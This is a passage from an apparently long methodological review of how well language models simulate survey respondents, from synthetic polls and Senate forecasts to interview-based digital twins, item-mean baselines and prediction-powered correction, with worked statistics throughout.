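| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Willingness to vote for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |

The two best results are close to what a second human poll of the same size would achieve. But the language model had the least to contribute on those two questions, because the profiles already contained party, ideology and past vote, which according to Morris and colleagues account for over 95% of the variance in the answers. An ordinary regression on the same variables would presumably have done about as well. GPT-5.4 did much worse on questions where the answer depended on recent news or on views that don't follow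 party lines, and a client would most need a new poll for those questions.

Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger human sample is more accurate because individual differences average out. Simulated people all get their answers from the same model, so any error the model makes on a question affects all of them and does not average out.

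The errors were larger within parties than in the national figures, at 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The model's predictions for each party were too close to an even split, and such errors can cancel out in the national total. Suppose that 90% of one party and 10% of an equally large party approve of a president. Predictions of 78% and 22% are each 12 points out, but their average is still the correct 50%.

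Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of the 6.6-point error to the predicted political profiles and the remaining 3.0 to GPT-5.4. That division is doubtful because the 3.6 points measure errors in traits such as party and past vote, while the 6.6 points measure errors in answers to other questions. Errors from the two sources can also cancel or reinforce each other. A cleaner test would give GPT-5.4 the real profiles of people whose answers are known.

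### The 2026 Senate elections

Forecasting an election before the vote is a fairer test of prediction because the results do not exist yet. Argyle and colleagues compared GPT-3 with American voters mostly on elections that the model could have read about. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol and completed their forecasts five weeks before the vote.

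The researchers simulated 14 competitive Senate races with 1,000 personas per state to predict the two-party margin, the gap between the Democratic and Republican vote shares. They drew the personas from a detailed population table that they had adjusted to fit the 2024 election results, so some of the forecasts' accuracy came from real votes and not from the language model.

| | GPT-6-sol personas | Polling averages, same day |
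|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in favour of Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives extra weight to large misses. These figures look worse than the poll errors above partly because they measure errors in the margin. A candidate predicted to get 52% who gets 48% is 4 points out on vote share but 8 points out on the margin.

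Much of the gap between the two methods comes from their overall lean, or average error. Mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so removing the lean leaves √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the personas and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or 5.1 points, for the polls. The polls were still better, but by less than one point. With only 14 races, one more correct winner is very weak evidence that a method is better. The argument against synthetic polls here is that they are less accurate even on a subject that language models know well, and Verasight makes the same point by calling elections "arguably a best-case scenario".

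### Errors for particular groups

On September 30, 2026, the Pew Research Center, a well-known American survey organisation, published its own test of whether AI models given profiles of survey respondents could reproduce high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that these digital twins did a poor job, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew has a stake in human surveys and regards speaking to the public as essential to measuring opinion.

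*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In the Senate races, by contrast, Verasight's personas generally got the direction of demographic divides right (the correlation with a large voter poll was 0.79) but made them too small. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

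These findings are compatible if the distortion depends on the question, as Ratto (2026) found in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*. Ratto compared three leading language models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven subjects from health to crime. The models compressed the differences between groups on some subjects and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Two models could distort the same group differently on the same question. Across all questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

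Ratto also applied a group version of the item-mean baseline. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average.

A model can do worse than predicting the overall average for every group, even when it correctly predicts which group scores higher. Suppose two equally large groups average 55 and 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. Predicting the overall average of 50 for both is off by 5 points for each group. A model that predicts 62 and 38 is off by 7 points for each, while one that compresses the difference to 52 and 48 is off by only 3. A model that compresses the difference therefore does worse than the overall average only if it also gets the overall level wrong or puts the groups in the wrong order.

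Since the direction of the distortion varies, no single adjustment will correct it. Widening the differences between groups would make Verasight's Senate personas more accurate but Pew's digital twins less accurate. A user who needs figures for separate groups has to check them against human answers on the same subject.

### Repeatable errors

Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr checked their method by repeating a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves with human participants, as their research network explains in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They also generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, which brought the total to 11,648 observations of 123 variables.

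They generated the synthetic respondents in three ways, and the choice strongly affected how well results from one week matched those from another:

| Source of the answers | Average consistency pass rate |
|---|---|
| One prompt that produces a whole batch of respondents | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| A varied set of personas first, then a larger sample built from them | 0.86 |
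| Human samples | 0.87 |

The best method was almost as repeatable as a human survey. But agreement between synthetic and human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved this agreement much less than repeatability. A model that wrongly predicts that most people dislike the taste of a soya burger can give the same wrong result every week. Demographic details and broad preferences were fairly repeatable, while perceptions of products and relationships between variables were much less repeatable.

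Three weeks is also a short test of stability. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, gave ChatGPT personas matched to respondents in the American National Election Studies. The overall opinions looked similar to the respondents' opinions, but the same prompt gave different results over three months. A researcher who wants to repeat a synthetic survey later should therefore use exactly the same version of the model, which is easiest with open weights.

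### How much human data a model is worth

An average error of 6 points may be good or bad, depending on what else the user could have done. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose comparing a language model with a conventional statistical model that learns from data on the question at hand. The language model's equivalent sample size is the amount of such data the conventional model needs to predict equally well. If e(n) is the conventional model's prediction error after training on n observations, it is

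n* = the smallest n for which e(n) ≤ e_LLM,

where e_LLM is the language model's error.

Suppose a conventional model has an average error of 12 points when it learns from 100 people, 9 points from 400, and 8 points from 1,000. A language model with an error of 9 points then predicts as well as the conventional model does with data from 400 people. If interviewing 400 people is cheap, the language model saves little money, even if its score looks impressive. A language model's error could also be so low that the conventional model could not match it with any amount of data.

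To estimate e(n), Gao and colleagues trained flexible machine-learning models on samples of increasing size and tested them on people outside the training sample. They also derived a way to express the statistical uncertainty in the result. They applied the measure to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households, and found that language models contain considerable information about some economic variables and much less about others.

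The number depends on which conventional model is used for comparison. A model that learns quickly needs fewer observations to match the language model, which makes the same language model look less valuable. The measure also treats the language model and human data as alternatives, although a researcher with some human data can use both.

### Correcting predictions with human answers

One way to combine them is prediction-powered inference. A researcher obtains model predictions for a large group of people and asks a random subset of them the actual question. The subset shows how far the predictions are off on average, and the researcher subtracts that error from the average for the whole group:

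estimate = (average prediction for everyone) + (average answer in the subset − average prediction in the subset).

Suppose a model predicts support for a policy among 10,000 people, and the average prediction is 0.60. A researcher interviews 500 of them. For these 500, the average prediction is 0.58 but actual support is 0.50. The predictions are 0.08 too high on average, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 people is 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52.

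The model's predictions are on average 0.02 lower for the 500 people interviewed than for the whole group, which suggests that the interviews reached slightly too many opponents of the policy. The correction therefore adds 0.02 to the 0.50 from the interviews, giving an estimate of 0.52.

If the 500 are a true random sample, the estimate is right on average even when the model is badly biased. A model that overstated everyone's support by another 0.20 would give averages of 0.80 and 0.78, but the estimate would still be 0.52. The benefit depends on how closely the model's predictions follow the differences between the 500 people's answers. If the predictions are unrelated to the answers, the extra 0.02 is only noise.

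Researchers can limit this risk by using only part of the adjustment. Writing Ȳ for the average human answer, f̄_all for the average prediction for everyone and f̄_sub for the average prediction in the subset, the estimate becomes

Ȳ + λ(f̄_all − f̄_sub).

Setting λ to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The best value is the slope from a regression of people's answers on the predictions. With n interviews and N predictions, the variance of the estimate at that value is

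(σ² / n) × [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)],

where σ² is the variance of the answers and ρ is the correlation between answers and predictions across people. Without a model the variance is σ²/n, so the expression in square brackets is the gain.

For 500 interviews and 10,000 predictions, this formula shows how many interviews would give the same precision without a model. The middle column assumes that the predictions vary as much as the human answers do.

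| Correlation across people | Equivalent interviews, λ = 1 | Equivalent interviews, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 320 | 520 |
| 0.4 | 420 | 590 |
| 0.6 | 620 | 760 |
| 0.8 | 1,160 | 1,280 |

In this example, the full correction is worse than discarding the model when the correlation is below 0.5. Using the best λ is never worse than discarding the model, but the gain from a weak model is small. At the squared correlation of 4.44% that Ahn and colleagues found for GPT-4.1, 10,000 predictions would help as much as about 22 extra interviews. For the single outcome on which Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.555, the same number of predictions would help as much as about 200. A synthetic sample can therefore get a national average nearly right and still add almost nothing to a human survey, because the number of interviews it saves depends on how well the model predicts individuals.

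The same approach works for experiments. The researcher corrects the average in each group and subtracts one from the other. If the corrected averages are 0.52 with a leaflet and 0.47 without it, the estimated effect is 0.05. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* develops several estimators of this kind for randomised experiments in which there is a prediction for every participant but an answer from only some. One version sets a separate λ for each group, which is useful when a model predicts answers better under one condition than the other. The paper's software also helps researchers decide how to divide a budget between interviews and predictions.

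The guarantee holds only if the human subset is random. If supporters of the policy are more willing to be interviewed than opponents with the same predictions, the corrected estimate will be too high, just as an ordinary survey's would be. The researcher also needs new interviews for each new question, since an error of 0.08 on one policy doesn't predict the error on another.

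## Predicting what one person will answer

The best predictions so far of individual people's answers come from a Stanford project that gave language models transcripts of long interviews with the people they were to imitate.

### Agents built from two-hour interviews

In the summer of 2024, Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, using a script from the American Voices Project. The script begins with the person's life story and moves on to family, work, health, money, politics and religion. The interviewer also asked follow-up questions of its own, about 82 per person, and the participants' replies averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated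 everything except the interview.

To simulate a participant, the researchers put the transcript into the prompt and told the model to answer as that person. In the first version of the paper, the agents matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Anthis, Liu and colleagues cite this result in *Position* (2025) as evidence that simulation is a promising research method.

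The 85% is a normalised accuracy, meaning the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. The current version of the paper leaves out 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. On the other 150, the interview agents built on GPT-4o gave the participant's own answer 65.6% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the ratio is about 83%. Most of the headline figure can be reached without knowing anything about the person, since giving everyone the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, for a ratio of 75%.

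The current version also repeats the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the participant wrote | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

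Guessing the most common answer falls 20.2 points short of people's own consistency. With the interview and the survey answers, Opus 5.5 closed about two thirds of that gap. With the interview alone, Opus 5.5 closed half and GPT-4o a little under a third. Demographic details hardly helped Opus 5.5, and GPT-4o did worse with them than guessing the most common answer.

A further test on 200 participants compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. The demographic simulations agreed with the generic one on 75% of answers and with the real person on 61%. Simulations given interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic one on 64% and with the real person on 73%. This is good evidence that a recent model can predict particular people's answers on some subjects.

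The length of the interview had only a modest effect on accuracy. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. A bullet-point summary of the facts in the interview scored 68.7%, so how people phrase their answers seems to add little predictive information beyond those facts.

The agents were much worse at predicting behaviour in the economic games, such as how much money a participant would give to a stranger. Their average error was about the same as if they had predicted the sample mean for everyone. Within each game, the correlation between the interview agents' choices and participants' choices averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between participants' own choices two weeks apart. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

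An intermediate version of the paper, which a Stanford site lists as a working paper, was called *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. The current title makes the more modest claim that rich self-reports increase accuracy and reduce distortion. After the original data collection and analysis, three of the paper's authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

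Interviews worked less well in a test of product ideas. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed knowledge workers about how they do their jobs and built an agent for each worker. The agents and the workers then evaluated the same ideas for new AI products. The agents failed to reproduce the judgements of the specific people they were built from, and Wang and Siu call them "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise". Interviewing people about a related subject, in this case their work, therefore does not guarantee that an agent will predict their answers.

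### The Twin-2K-500 benchmark

Toubia and colleagues built their digital twins from survey answers instead of interviews. The first three waves of Twin-2K-500 covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and included well-known behavioural experiments. Each twin's prompt contained one participant's answers from these waves, except the answers to questions repeated in the fourth wave, which the twin had to predict.

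The twins' reported accuracy of about 72%, or 88% of people's retest accuracy, looks similar to Park and colleagues' first result. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation and added the item-mean baseline, which uses no information about individual participants. The twins, which were given hundreds of each participant's answers, had an accuracy of 72.65%, or 89.0% of the retest accuracy of 81.63%. The baseline was more accurate, at 75.56%, or 92.6% of the retest accuracy.

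### Four datasets

Ahn and colleagues suspected this was a general problem. They reviewed 77 papers on using language models as stand-ins for people; 61 favoured the practice and 16 criticised it. The few favourable papers that tested predictions for individuals had all averaged some measure of error or agreement, which can hide the problem.

They then analysed four public datasets. Two were Twin-2K-500 and the studies by Peng and colleagues, which drew participants from the same pool. The third was the set of predictions Argyle and colleagues had made with GPT-3 for the American National Election Studies. The fourth was SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments with more than 400,000 participants. Its developers had trained a model, Socrates, on 170 of them, and Ahn and colleagues tested that model on the other 40.

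| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Squared correlation of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election studies | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The datasets use different definitions of accuracy, so accuracies can be compared only within a row. The baseline had higher accuracy in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. Ahn and colleagues call such models item-mean surrogates, because much of their accuracy comes from predicting how people in general answer each item.

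GPT-3, the oldest model, has the highest squared correlation, mainly because of the items it was tested on. Only four items from the election studies were suitable for the analysis. The squared correlation was about 21% for ideology and 19% for party identification, compared with 5% for interest in politics and almost zero for patriotism. Ideology and party identification are unusually easy to predict because they are closely related to each other and to other political answers.

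Other researchers have found similarly weak correlations when they compare people's answers to the same item. In *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, Stojanov (2026) matched personas to people who had completed a questionnaire covering 91 psychological constructs. According to Ahn and colleagues, the average correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, depending on the persona. Squared, these correspond to about 1% to 8% of the variance.

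### Is the item mean a fair rival?

The baseline has an advantage because it uses human answers to the item and the language model does not. It could therefore be more accurate either because the model fails to distinguish people or because the model gets the average answer wrong. In Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1's average for an item was off by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. With errors of that size, a model could be less accurate than the baseline even if it captured much of how individuals differ.

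Comparing accuracies therefore tests whether a model is useful, while correlating deviations gives better evidence of whether it can distinguish between individuals. When Ahn and colleagues subtracted the model's own item means from its predictions, so that errors in those means no longer counted, GPT-4.1's score on Peng and colleagues' studies rose from 4.4% to 5.7%, which is still low.

A score of 5.7% means that the model could improve the baseline. If a researcher knew the human item means and added GPT-4.1's deviations to them, scaled to minimise error, the mean squared error would fall by 5.7% and the typical error by about 3%. The best predictor would use both the model and the baseline, because they contain different information.

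The baseline also needs few respondents to match GPT-4.1. If answers are roughly bell-shaped, predicting a person's answer from the average of n other people makes the typical error √(1 + 1/n) times as large as predicting it from the true average. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the average error was 24.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 23.1 for the baseline, a ratio of 1.05. Setting √(1 + 1/n) equal to 1.05 gives an n of about 10, so asking ten people the question and predicting their average for everyone else would be about as accurate as giving GPT-4.1 a detailed record of each person.

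Sometimes a researcher doesn't even need ten new respondents. Park and colleagues predicted that each participant would give the most common answer from the public 2022 General Social Survey, conducted two years before their own study. These predictions were right 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions the two surveys shared. For an established question, an old survey can therefore supply a baseline almost as good as one from the new sample.

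When researchers have no human answers and cannot collect any, a language model may still be the best option.

### How much there is to predict

A low correlation could also come from noise in people's answers. Ahn and colleagues tested this with the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, where the test-retest ceiling is 61.2%. GPT-4.1-mini's squared correlation was 5.3%, about 9% of that ceiling, so most of the variation it missed was stable.

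Of the 61.2 percentage points of stable signal, 6.4 were person signal and 54.8 were person-by-item signal, about 8.5 times as much. The researchers then estimated how much of each could be predicted from GPT-4.1-mini's answers and how much from the participant's own earlier answer to the same item:

| Predictor | Share of person signal recovered | Share of person-by-item signal recovered |
|---|---|---|
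| GPT-4.1-mini | 32% | 10% |
| The person's own earlier answer | 88% | 58% |

A person's earlier answer is noisy, but it is still a demanding comparison for a digital twin, which is useful mainly for questions the person has not yet answered. The earlier answer does show that the person-by-item signal is real and that a predictor with the right information can capture more than half of it.

Person-by-item signal includes the effects of ordinary traits that raise some answers and lower others, as well as personal quirks that no general description could reveal, like the taste for jazz in the earlier example. Suppose a conservative voter answers 20 points above average on a question about stricter border controls and 20 points below average on one about stricter gun laws. Her average deviation is zero, so the effect of her ideology counts entirely as person-by-item signal and adds nothing to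 her person signal, although anyone who knew she was conservative could have predicted both answers.

This reading fits the results of Peng and colleagues' studies, in which GPT-4.1, given only demographic details, recovered some person-by-item signal (3.1 percentage points of the variance in deviations) but no person signal. A general description can therefore help predict a person's answers to particular questions.

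The ratio of 8.5 also depends on the choice of questions. The person-by-item signal was about three times as large as the person signal for the ten Twin-2K-500 items about people's own support for policies, and about 19 times as large for the 29 items outside the policy task. Nobody answered an item twice in Peng and colleagues' studies, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume the same test-retest ceiling for them, and obtained a ratio of 3.6. In all these cases, most of the stable differences between people still concern particular questions.

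### Missing information or unused information

A model can miss stable differences between people because its prompt lacks the relevant information or because the model uses the information in the prompt poorly. The first problem requires collecting more data about people, and the second requires a better model or method.

Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression to check what an ordinary statistical method could extract from the same survey records. Ridge regression is a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. For each item, they fitted the regression to some participants' data, relating their answers on that item to the rest of their records. They then used it to predict the deviations of participants left out of the fitting.

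The regression's squared correlation was 9.0% in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the language models. The records therefore contained useful information that the language models did not use. The regression could learn from other people's answers to the item, whereas a language model has to rely on what it learned in training about how, say, a personality score relates to a choice in an unfamiliar experiment. Ahn and colleagues present the regression as a reference rather than a competitor on equal terms.

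Missing information probably matters too. In Twin-2K-500, even the regression's 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable 61.2%. The rest of the stable part is either absent from the records or related to them in ways a linear method cannot find.

The language model also did much better on some questions than on others. GPT-4.1-mini recovered person-by-item signal worth 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations on questions about people's own support for ten policies. It recovered 1.5 points on questions about what share of the public supported those policies, and 0.4 on the remaining 29 items. Those 29 items had nearly as much stable person-by-item signal as the policy items (49.7 points compared with 55.7), so a lack of stable signal cannot explain the difference. A person's politics is easy to infer from a survey record and bears directly on their support for a policy, but it is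 less clear what in the record would reveal their guess about public opinion.

Park and colleagues' interviews came closer to providing the information needed to predict a person's answers. The researchers estimate that an interview contains the answer to about one survey question in ten and gives a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to report having a supervisor at work.

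They also compared the simulations with decision trees, a machine-learning method, trained on about 840 other participants' answers to each question. The trees used a person's demographic details and other survey and personality answers, and were right 72.6% of the time. With similar information, Opus 5.5 was right 69.3% of the time. Adding the interview raised this to 72.8%, about the same as the trees, even though the model was given nobody else's answers to the question. The trees still reached 69.8% when trained on only 200 people.

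Converting the interview transcripts into numbers for the trees did not help. Trees given these numbers were right 61.6% of the time. Opus 5.5 was right 69.4% of the time when it read the same transcripts, so a language model can use an account of someone's life in a way that this simpler method can't.

These results are much better than those of Ahn and colleagues, possibly because Park and colleagues used a newer model, longer descriptions, and questions about attitudes and circumstances that the interviews often touched on. The model explains some of the gap, because GPT-4o was 4.5 points less accurate than Opus 5.5 when given the same interviews and survey answers. But Opus 5.5 still did badly on the economic games, so a better model was not enough when the information it was given had little to do with the behaviour.

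### Personality from Facebook posts

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could fill in a personality questionnaire as a particular person after reading that person's social media posts. They used GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, all of which are now old. The 125 people in the study were Facebook users who had each written at least 25 posts and taken a test of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each model read a user's posts, about 870 words on average, and answered 60 questionnaire items. The researchers converted the answers into a score from 1 to 5 for each trait and compared these with the user's own scores.

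A model can have a low average error without any information about the person. On openness, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 points when it answered one questionnaire item at a time, compared with 0.68 for a score drawn at random from a large reference population. But Gemma and Llama were off by only 0.47 without being given any posts, because their default answers happened to be close to the typical user's.

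A random draw is also a weak baseline. If two people's scores come from the same normal distribution, the average gap between them is about 41% larger than the average gap between one person's score and the mean. A model that predicted the average score for everyone would therefore beat the random draw comfortably without using any information about the individuals.

Di Cursi and colleagues split the users by their true scores to look for differences hidden by the averages. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest scores. The users were generally very open, with a median score of 4.25 out of 5, so a model that predicted high openness for everyone would do well on most of them and badly on the exceptions. Across traits and models, predictions for people with extreme scores often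 stayed close to the centre, or were accurate at one end of the scale and inaccurate at the other.

Larger errors for unusual people are partly unavoidable, however, because a predictor with limited information is most accurate overall when it stays close to the mean. Suppose the average extraversion score is 3.4 and the best available predictor explains a quarter of the variance. For people whose true score is 5, its average prediction would be 3.4 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 3.8, which is 1.2 points too low even though it uses its information perfectly. Errors at the extremes therefore show that a prediction gives little information about the individual, but not whether the model used the posts poorly or the posts contained too little information.

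Comparing predictions with and without posts is more informative. Posts reduced GPT-4's error on openness from 0.58 to 0.50 and on agreeableness from 0.69 to 0.60. Other models sometimes improved more, but they had larger errors without posts. When Llama answered the whole questionnaire at once, posts reduced its error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68, which was still higher than Gemma's error of 0.57 without posts. In other cases, posts made no difference or made the predictions worse. Longer texts did not reliably help either, although the researchers examined only the six longest in detail.

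Di Cursi and colleagues then gave the models each user's true trait scores instead of the posts, so the models only had to turn a known personality into consistent questionnaire answers. GPT-4 did this well for extraversion and neuroticism, including for people with very high or low scores, and less clearly for the other traits. The small models often stayed close to the baselines for at least one of these extreme groups. Missing information cannot explain their failures, because the prompt contained the scores they had to reproduce. GPT-4 had more difficulty working out someone's personality from their posts than answering consistently with known scores.

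### Other models and fine-tuning

Changing the model did little to improve the predictions that Ahn and colleagues examined. With the most detailed personas in Peng and colleagues' studies, the squared correlation was 2.2% for GPT-5, 2.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4% for DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 scored 3.1% at the default temperature. Its 4.4% at temperature zero is not quite comparable, because random variation between answers lowers the correlation at the default temperature. The newer models were not consistently better, and none of these models is among the best of late 2026.

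Predictions improved with more information about each person. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1's squared correlation rose from 0.1% with no persona to 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with the full survey record.

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, here people's survey answers. Ahn and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models with their original versions:

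| | GPT-4.1 on Peng and colleagues' studies | GPT-4.1-mini on Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread relative to the human spread | 63% → 93% | 58% → 72% |
| Person-by-item signal recovered, percentage points of variance | 4.3 → 1.7 | 5.7 → 0.5 |
| Correlation with human item means | 0.77 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |

After fine-tuning, the models' answers varied more, as human answers do, but the variation matched the differences between the actual people less closely. The models also became worse at predicting which items receive high or low answers. A developer who checked only the spread of answers would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the simulation more realistic.

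Park and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% when it had the interviews and survey answers, higher than Opus 5.5. It reached only 62.2% when trained with demographic details alone, so the gain depended on the personal information.

One difference is that Qwen learned from other participants' answers to the same questions it was later tested on, while GPT-4.1 learned from answers to one set of questions and was tested on new studies. SocSci210 suggests that this matters. A version of Socrates trained directly on human answers had a squared correlation of 7.6% on the studies used in its training but only 0.7% on the 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, scored 1.5% on the first group of studies and 1.8% on the new ones.

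The result for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini is harder to explain. Toubia and colleagues trained it lightly on 500 people's records from the same dataset, yet its predictions became worse. Fine-tuning can therefore fail even on familiar questions. It is most promising for an organisation that repeats the same questionnaire and can check the predictions on people left out of the training. For new questions, the results for Socrates and the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 give little reason to expect that training on old answers will help a model tell people apart.

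## Giving the model a description of the person

In persona conditioning, the model stays the same from person to person, so everything specific to a person has to come from the prompt. The researcher's choice of what to include there affects how well the model distinguishes between people.

### From a record to an answer

The researcher starts with a record of the person, such as demographic details, an interview transcript, answers to earlier questionnaires or scores on psychological tests. Much of a long record may have nothing to do with the new question. The researcher can shorten it by having a model summarise it, or by retrieving only the earlier answers most closely related to the question. The prompt then combines this description with the question and the permitted answers, as in this invented example:

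> Predict how the person described below would answer the question.
>
> The person is 58, lives in the Midwest, trained as a nurse and is a political independent.
>
> Earlier answers: How often do you buy things on impulse? Rarely. Do you compare prices before buying? Always.
>
> Question: Would you buy this blender for $45? Reply with 1 for yes or 2 for no.

The researcher then takes the number the model writes, or compares the probabilities of "1" and "2". A demographic persona would leave out the earlier answers, and a persona built from test scores might replace them with "Impulsiveness: 2 out of 5".

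Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, gave 18 models profiles of respondents to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey. They found that changing only the order of the information in the profiles could shift the estimate of public opinion by ten percentage points or more. A careful researcher would therefore try several orders and average the results.

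### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues, a team of 23 researchers mostly at Columbia University, ran the broadest comparison of such prompts. They invited the people surveyed for Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy and politics to luxury goods and hiring algorithms. They preregistered all the studies and their 164 outcomes. In total, 1,784 people took part, each in seven or eight studies on average.

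Each digital twin was GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of one person's earlier answers in its prompt. These covered more than 500 questions, including 279 from personality tests and 85 that measured cognitive ability. The twin answered the same version of each new survey as the person had. For comparison, the researchers ran the model with only 14 demographic details about the person, ran it again with no information about the person, and drew answers at random without any model.

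| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a prompt with nothing about the person, and its advantage over demographic details was not statistically significant. It did more for the correlation, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. (The model had a small positive correlation even with no information about the person because some studies showed different participants different versions of a question.)

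The researchers also tried a summary about 13,000 characters long, which gave test scores and percentile ranks instead of every question and answer. GPT-4.1 performed about as well with the summary as with the full record, so the record's extra length helped little.

Peng and colleagues also compared the twins with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. For each outcome, they trained XGBoost on some participants' records and answers, then had it predict the answers of the rest. The twins' correlation matched that of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, but their accuracy matched that of XGBoost trained on only about 75. Even when trained on 650 people, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. The records therefore seem to contain limited information about these outcomes, at least in a form that either method can use.

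### Why more detail barely changes accuracy

Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographic details rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while twins with full records might answer 3 and 5. The average error is 1 point either way, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

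A weak correlation also cannot reduce error by much. Suppose predictions have the right average, a correlation of r with people's answers, and a standard deviation s times the human one. Their mean squared error, divided by the variance of the human answers, is

1 + s² − 2rs.

Giving everyone the average answer means s = 0, which gives an error of 1. The error is lowest when s equals r, where it is 1 − r². With r at 0.197, this is 0.961, so the typical error falls by only about 2%. Raising r from 0.145 to 0.197 lowers the best achievable typical error by about 1%. Since the average error in the mega-study was about a quarter of the scale, this would add roughly 0.002 to accuracy, the same as the difference between the demographic and full prompts in the table.

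By the same formula, any s above 2r gives a larger error than predicting the average for everyone. Ahn and colleagues put the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions in these studies at 63% of the human spread. With s at 0.63 and r at 0.197, the squared error is about 15% higher than predicting the average would give. The twins' answers therefore vary too little to resemble a human sample, but they would predict individuals more accurately if they varied even less, because they carry little information about each person.

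### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five systematic differences between the twins and the people they represented. One is "insufficient individuation", meaning that the twins were too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than the people's answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the answer of the person it represented, but only 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no information about anyone.

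This comparison of distances is weaker evidence than it seems. If a predictor scales its answers optimally, their typical distance is r standard deviations from the average answer and √(1 − r²) from the person's own answer. When r is 0.5, these distances are 0.50 and 0.87. Even an optimally scaled twin would therefore be closer to the average answer than to its own person unless r exceeded about 0.71.

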